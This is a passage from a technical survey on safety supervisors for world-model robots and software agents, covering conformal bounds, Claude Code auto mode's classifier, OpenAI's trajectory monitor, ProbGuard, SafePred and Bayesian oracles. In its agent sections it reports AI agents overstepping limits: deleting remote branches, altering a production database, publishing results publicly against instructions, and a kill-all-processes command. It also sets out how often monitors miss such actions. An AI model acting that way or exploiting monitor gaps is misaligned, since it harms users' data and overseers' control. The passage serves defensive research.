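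Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past two obstacles, with 16 runs in each condition. They counted the steps in each run where a learned safety value was below the threshold. When they varied the speed at random, the count fell from 3.8 with a fixed threshold to 2.0 with ACoFi, out of about 600 steps. When they varied the steering, it fell from 4.8 to 1.7. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the count fell from 140 to 20 at the strictest setting. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a supervisor.

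In these results, a step counts as unsafe if the learned value function rated it unsafe, whether or not a collision occurred. If the value function was wrong about a state, the count was wrong too. The guarantee also depends on the learned value function. In the long run, the learned value falls below the predicted bound on at most a chosen share of steps, which was 20% in the first test. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not claim that the backup policy is safe.

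### The gap between prediction and observation

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, leave the value function out of the warning signal and compare the latent states themselves. At every step, the supervisor does the following:

1. Encode the new observation as z and measure its distance from the latent state ẑ that the model had predicted. This is the prediction error e = ‖z − ẑ‖.
2. Compute an error radius q from the recent errors by adaptive conformal inference, and cap it at a limit q_max taken from recorded runs.
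3. Predict the next latent state for the proposed action, and search within the radius around it for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. Accept the action if this lowest value is above a threshold δ. Otherwise let the backup policy act.

The supervisor starts with the full radius q_max because it has no error measurements yet. If the predictions prove accurate, the radius shrinks and the supervisor refuses less often. The cap keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real, although some states within the cap may also be impossible.

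If the model includes a decoder, an operator can look at the state the search found. In one run with a robot arm, the decoded image showed a vase toppling, which explained why the supervisor had intervened.

The distance e compares the observation with a single predicted outcome, so it counts harmless randomness as error. Cao and Bansal saw this in a test with a tomato, whose chaotic bouncing made the error jump in the middle of a run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) makes the same objection to prediction error in general and instead scores how well the observed outcome fits the model's whole range of possible outcomes. With the same world model, that score detected failures better than either the prediction error or the model's uncertainty.

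An error that matters can also be small. *MEND* (2026) reports that a few parts of the latent state account for a disproportionate share of the total prediction error. If the model is wrong only about the vase, the distance between the whole predicted and observed latent states may hardly change. If the encoder replaces a new maze with an old one, it may do so in both the prediction and the observation, so that the two match.

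### Tests on a slippery road, a simulated arm and a real one

Cao and Bansal trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They compared their supervisor with UNISafe, ACoFi and a plain latent safety filter. The car entered the zone at the tenth step and hit an obstacle under each of the other three supervisors.

UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed in the zone and stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement looked the same inside and outside the zone at every heading. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the situation was getting safer according to the learned value. The gap between prediction and observation rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The supervisor then widened its search, found states with low values and steered away in time. The researchers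 designed this single scenario to expose the weakness of the other signals, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

To compare the supervisors more broadly, they had a simulated robot arm lift a globe onto a shelf without knocking over a vase. The model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, their supervisor had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. The researchers then created mismatches by changing the time the model assumed between steps from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, and by feeding it images up to four steps old.

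With these mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many attempts unfinished, because the models disagreed so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's supervisor had the highest success rate, with more failures than UNISafe but far fewer than the other two. It left more attempts unfinished than under normal conditions. Cao and Bansal attribute the increase to the agent, which had never learned to resume the task after an interruption.

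Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. Cao and Bansal defend their own unfinished runs by pointing out that stalling the arm, unlike breaking a vase, does no permanent damage. The same argument favours UNISafe wherever a person can easily restart the robot.

The last test used a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded movements, 20 that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, under each of three conditions and with each of four supervisors, for a total of 480 runs. A good supervisor had to turn the failures into successes without making the successful movements fail.

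- Under normal conditions, all four supervisors rescued many of the failed runs.
- When the movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain filter and ACoFi rescued few. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's supervisor both rescued many.
- When the images were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other supervisors rescued half as many runs as theirs. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold in the run they examined, probably because an old image still looks like the training data.

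With 20 failed runs per condition, the difference in the last case is at most ten runs. The replayed movements also did not react to the supervisor's interventions, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation. Because of the search for the worst state, each decision took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was within the 67 milliseconds available.

### What the guarantee allows

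Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the error radius. Over a run of T steps, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT),

with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal. Here α is the target for adaptive conformal inference and λ its step size. The other two numbers come from the calibration of the cap. A share α_cal of new runs may be worse than the cap allows for, and in the rest, a share α_traj of steps may exceed it.

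In the simulation, α was 0.2, α_traj 0.1, λ 0.05 and α_cal 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, or ten seconds, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47, so with 95% probability, at most 47 of the 100 steps have an error outside the radius. On the real arm, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25, which raises the bound to 62 steps in 100 and lowers the probability that it holds to 75%. The third term shrinks in longer runs but the first two do not, so the bound never falls below 0.3 in the simulation or 0.45 on the real arm.

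These are upper limits, and the actual shares may be much lower. The bound doesn't identify which steps fall outside the radius, and they could all come in the last few seconds before a crash. It also covers only prediction error, so a step inside the radius can still end in a violation if the safety value is wrong. Steps outside the radius are often harmless. The bound therefore can't be used to calculate the number of failures, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

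The proof also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery zone that is missing from the calibration runs breaks this assumption. The supervisor's own interventions can also break it if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. If the world has changed so much that the error exceeds q_max at every step, the radius stays capped at q_max and is always too small.

### Warnings that come after the error

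Neither ACoFi nor Cao and Bansal's supervisor can react before the model has made a visible mistake. A coasting cart moves the same way on ice as on a dry floor, so every prediction is correct until the cart brakes. If it first brakes 5 m from the wall, the warning comes too late because the cart needs 8 m to stop.

Disagreement has the advantage that the supervisor can compute it before the action. The table lists which signals would respond in four situations, assuming the models were trained only on data from dry floors at speeds up to 4 m/s.

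| Situation | Disagreement | Inconsistent value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart coasts on ice | no | no | no |
| The cart has just braked on ice | no | yes | yes |
| The agent proposes driving at 8 m/s | probably | not yet | not yet |
| The encoder has dropped the hazard, and the latent states evolve as predicted | no | no | no |

A supervisor could combine the signals, for example by refusing an action if any of them is too high. This would catch more errors than using one signal, but it would also make every needless refusal that any of the three would cause alone. It would still accept the actions in the first and last rows.

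An early warning may not be enough either. Suppose the cart braked for half a second on the ice at 4 m/s and then sped up again. The model's prediction was off by 0.125 m and 0.5 m/s, a distance of 0.52 if a metre counts the same as a metre per second. The cart is now 8.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the agent proposes coasting to 6.5 m. By the dry-floor formula, the cart would then have 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 m to spare. The worst state within 0.52 of the prediction still has 1.3 m to spare, so a supervisor like Cao and Bansal's accepts. At the next decision it rejects coasting to 4.5 m, but the cart is already at 6.5 m and can no longer stop before the wall. ACoFi, with an allowance of 0.94 for the error it observed, makes the same two decisions.

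The correction makes the cart brake half a second sooner than it would under the uncorrected supervisor, and the cart hits the wall at 1.7 m/s instead of 2.6. The correction is too small because the error radius covers the mistake in only one step, while the safety value is still computed as if the brakes were dry for the whole stop. The extra stopping distance on ice grows with the square of the cart's speed, but the correction grows more slowly, so with a radius of 0.52 it is large enough only below about 1.7 m/s.

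An operator can get the warning earlier by having the cart brake briefly whenever it enters a new room, while the wall is still far away. If the prediction error jumps, the cart should stay below 1.5 m/s until the operator has recorded runs on that floor and retrained both the world model and the safety value.

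## Supervising AI agents that act through software

A software agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends messages. Its supervisor has the same job as the cart's, and the backup policy is often simpler, because the agent can stop and ask its user. Stopping usually does no harm, although an agent that halts halfway through changing a database can leave it broken. The harder part is predicting what an action will do. The Lipschitz margins for the cart assume that similar actions have similar outcomes, but similar commands can have very different outcomes.

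### One space in a delete command

On Linux and macOS, `rm -r data/old` deletes the folder `old` inside the folder `data`. With one extra space, `rm -r data /old` deletes the whole `data` folder, along with any folder called `old` at the top level of the disk. Neither command moves anything to a recycle bin. If `data/old` holds only leftovers and the rest of `data` holds 12,000 files that the user needs, the second command deletes all 12,000 along with the leftovers.

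To apply a Lipschitz bound, we can measure the distance between two commands by the number of characters that differ, and the outcome by the number of needed files lost. The two commands are one character apart and their outcomes differ by 12,000, so the Lipschitz constant L is at least 12,000 files per character. Suppose the agent then proposes `rm -r data/tmp`, which deletes another folder of leftovers. The nearest command in the records is `rm -r data/old`, which is three characters away and lost no needed files. With L = 12,000, the bound is 3 × 12,000 = 36,000 needed files lost, three times as many as exist, so the supervisor refuses the command.

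An engineer can shrink the cart's margin by placing tests closer together, but two different commands always differ by at least one character, so the bound for a new command never falls below 12,000 files. A supervisor that relied on this bound would refuse every command except exact copies of recorded safe ones.

A command identical to an earlier safe one can still be unsafe. Running `rm -r data/old` may have been harmless yesterday, but today it could delete the only copy of a report if someone has since moved it into that folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a similar example from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Using `git push` to upload code to the team's private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the repository is public. The supervisor therefore looks up the destination before it decides.

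Comparing effects works better than comparing text. A supervisor can list the files that each delete command would remove, and the lists for the two commands above would differ by thousands of entries. But the supervisor has to find out the effects in advance, and the margin was meant to make that unnecessary. An email's effect is hard to find out in advance because it depends on who reads the email and what they do next.

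It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. If an hour-old copy of `data` exists, the user loses an hour's work. But nobody can take back a published password, because a stranger may already have copied it, so the supervisor has to stop the agent from publishing it.

### A classifier tuned on logged incidents

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a supervisor, which Anthropic tuned and tested on real cases of agents overreaching. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, and one that tried to alter a production database.

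Auto mode lets the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project folder without a check. The user can review the edits later through version control. A language model judges all other actions in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or flags each action, flagging it when in doubt. The second stage reasons through the flagged actions and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway them towards a bad decision. More than twenty written rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion, and the model treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

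On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate on 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. The table shows this result alongside three others.

| Test of auto mode | Who measured it | Unsafe actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
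| Invented data leaks | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attacks in recorded coding sessions, after improvements | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | not published | 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure, because the actions came from real work, but it is also the least precise. It rests on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30%. The actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should see, so the classifier may do worse on new incidents.

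In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Whether an action is unsafe therefore depends on what the user permitted as well as on the damage, and users express permission vaguely. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

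Requests chosen for their ambiguity should be even harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a stress test of 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios. This is a second-hand account of a deliberately difficult test, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but a higher miss rate on ambiguous requests is consistent with Anthropic's own explanation of its misses.

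Without auto mode, the person reviewing an agent's actions is often tired. In the study with paid testers, one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so adding the human check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. But their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

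Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its data. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. So better information about the state helped with unfamiliar cases as well as the ones Anthropic had worked on.

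After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to do the task. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limits repeated attempts, but if three unsafe proposals each have an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is still a 43% chance that at least one does.

### Steps that are harmful only in combination

A supervisor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, its user told it to post results only on the company's chat system, but it followed a benchmark's instructions and published them on a public site. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

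OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and assesses what outcome they are leading to. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed what it calls a small set of earlier cases. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives neither the number of cases nor a miss rate. The replays were also inexact, since the model did not always attempt the same action again. One of the misses that OpenAI rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it could run. The command did no harm, but the right label for training a supervisor depends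 on what it would have done. Records of past behaviour also become less representative of an agent once it adapts to its supervisor.

### Counting moves between hand-chosen states

The second route predicts an action's consequences instead of comparing the action with past incidents. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, replaces continuity with a short list of yes-or-no questions written by an expert. For a household robot, these might ask whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Situations with the same answers count as the same state. Unlike the states of the automata that Tappler and colleagues learned from traces, these states are fixed in advance, and only the probabilities of moving between them are learned from the records.

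Suppose the records contain 27 steps that start with the stove on and the robot away but within the time limit. The robot was back in the kitchen after 17 of these steps, still away within the limit after 8, and over the limit after 2. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move the expert considers possible, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. The estimates become 18/30, 9/30 and 3/30, or 60%, 30% and 10%. The robot may stay away for several steps, so the chance that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 14%. If we ignore later absences, the chance of staying safe is 86%, so the supervisor intervenes if its threshold is 90%.

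The example also shows the method's weakness. The supervisor calculates the same 14% after one minute away as after nine, because the questions record only whether the limit has passed. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list this among the main threats to their results. They can bound the estimation error with enough data, but the bound does not cover a poor choice of states.

For the delete commands, an expert might ask whether the command removes anything outside the folder the user named, and whether a copy exists. The commands for `data/old` and `data/tmp` then lead to the same state, and the command with the extra space leads to a different one. Counting characters could not make this distinction. But someone has to think of the right questions, and the program that answers them has to interpret the command correctly.

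Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, not on commands or files. Without supervision, the agent acted unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Halting it whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but it completed only 10.4% of tasks. When it was instead warned and allowed to reconsider, it acted unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of tasks.

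In a driving simulator, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, but one warning came a hundredth of a second before the violation, which is less time than the check takes. At 50%, it flagged three quarters of the safe drives. The researchers built each model from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that keeping the error to at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and, for a stronger form of the guarantee, between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models.

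### Asking a language model what will happen

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, leave the choice of relevant features to a language model. Their supervisor watches an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The language model receives a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. It then does the following:

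1. Describe in words how the screen will change, and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
2. List the policies that these consequences would violate.

A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its action and plan. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the computer's version of Python to get one project running. The project then works, but other programs that depend on the old version may break.

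SafePred made an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, comply with the policies more often. The share of tasks in which the agent complied rose from 87.0 to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a set of office and programming tasks, and from 54.8 to 97.6% on WASP, where web pages contain hostile instructions. The agent also completed more tasks on both. A language model judged compliance, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the supervisor.

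Prediction accounts for only part of the improvement. Just showing the agent the policies raised compliance to 92.0% on OS-Harm and 89.3% on WASP. On the tasks with delayed risks, which are the reason for using prediction, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time without a supervisor. SafePred raised this to 100%. A general safety reminder did too, but with it the agent completed hardly any of these tasks. These results are weak evidence that prediction prevents delayed harm.

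The error in the language model's predictions has no guaranteed limit. The model may flag the space in `rm -r data /old` because its training data describes such mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for another command.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of supervision with four newer models. Each model acted as the agent and predicted the consequences of its own actions. The table compares runs without prediction to runs in which a negative prediction blocked the action. The safety score, out of 100, measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, files and information in digital office work. The completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. The last column is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

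| Model | Safety score, office work | Completion score, office work | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models safer in office work but helped only one in the household. It also used 6.3 times as much text processing per office task. When the agent could consult the predictions but was free to ignore them, two of the models scored lower on safety in office work.

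Zhao and colleagues also checked predictions against recorded runs. Several models detected far fewer of the risky steps when they had to predict more than one step ahead. But their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high, because most steps are harmless.

The researchers tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text while keeping the verdict on each action. With Qwen, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but the completion score fell by about ten points. The verdicts evidently keep the agent safe, while the explanations help it find another way to do its task. When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, the safety score rose to 90.1, but the completion score dropped to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

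In a last variation, the supervisor ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the real result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than when the supervisor used the language model's predictions. Knowing the exact effect of one action did not prevent violations later in the run.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) builds on a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees may be probabilities and may hold only in the limit of unlimited data. Each system has three parts: a world model, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions or whole policies against the specification. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has all three for a small world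 that someone can write down. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether the same can work for AI systems as capable as people.

Later supervisors for agents have similar parts but different limitations. ProbGuard has a learned world model, a list of unsafe states and a program that calculates the probability of reaching them, but it only covers worlds that an expert has reduced to a few questions. SafePred accepts almost any situation describable in words but offers no guarantee. The specification may be the hardest part for software agents. Auto mode usually predicted the damage but failed to judge correctly whether the user had consented, which a better world model would not fix.

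Bengio and colleagues address the verifier. Their supervisor considers many theories of how the world works instead of committing to one world model, and weights each theory by the probability that it is true given the data so far. Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger that only a few of them predict. Using the most pessimistic theory could block nearly every action because of one far-fetched theory. The supervisor instead uses the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm.

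Suppose the agent proposes deleting `data`, and the supervisor has three theories about whether a copy exists:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete copy exists | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| The copy lacks some files | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| No copy exists | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the supervisor uses 20% as the risk of harm. The weighted average is 10%, and the most pessimistic theory gives 90%. If the operator tolerates a risk of up to 15%, this supervisor refuses the deletion, while one that used the average would accept it.

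To prove this, let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the chosen theory, and w* and h* those of the true one. The chosen theory has the largest product of weight and harm probability, so wh ≥ w*h*. With enough independent data, the true theory has the largest weight, so w* ≥ w. Therefore h ≥ h*, and the supervisor no longer underestimates the risk.

Until it has enough observations, the supervisor can underestimate the risk. In the example, if no copy exists, the true risk is 90%, but the supervisor estimates 20%. It corrects this only after further observations have raised the weight of the third theory, and the theorem doesn't give the number required. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound for data that are not independent. Such bounds hold only with a certain probability, and tightening them generally lowers that probability.

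The result for independent data rests on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on the list and starts with a weight above zero.
- The theories can be numbered one by one, and no two make identical predictions about the data.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as when someone samples steps at random from many runs of an unchanging agent.
- The supervisor can calculate the weights, although in practice a neural network would have to approximate them.
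- The data contain information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the collection of such data to future work.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If the true theory is missing, the weight shifts to the theories that fit the data best, which may still be wrong about harm. Suppose another team also keeps its files in `data`, and none of the three theories allows for this. A complete copy of the user's own files then makes the deletion look safe, and more checks on that copy will not reveal the risk to the other team.
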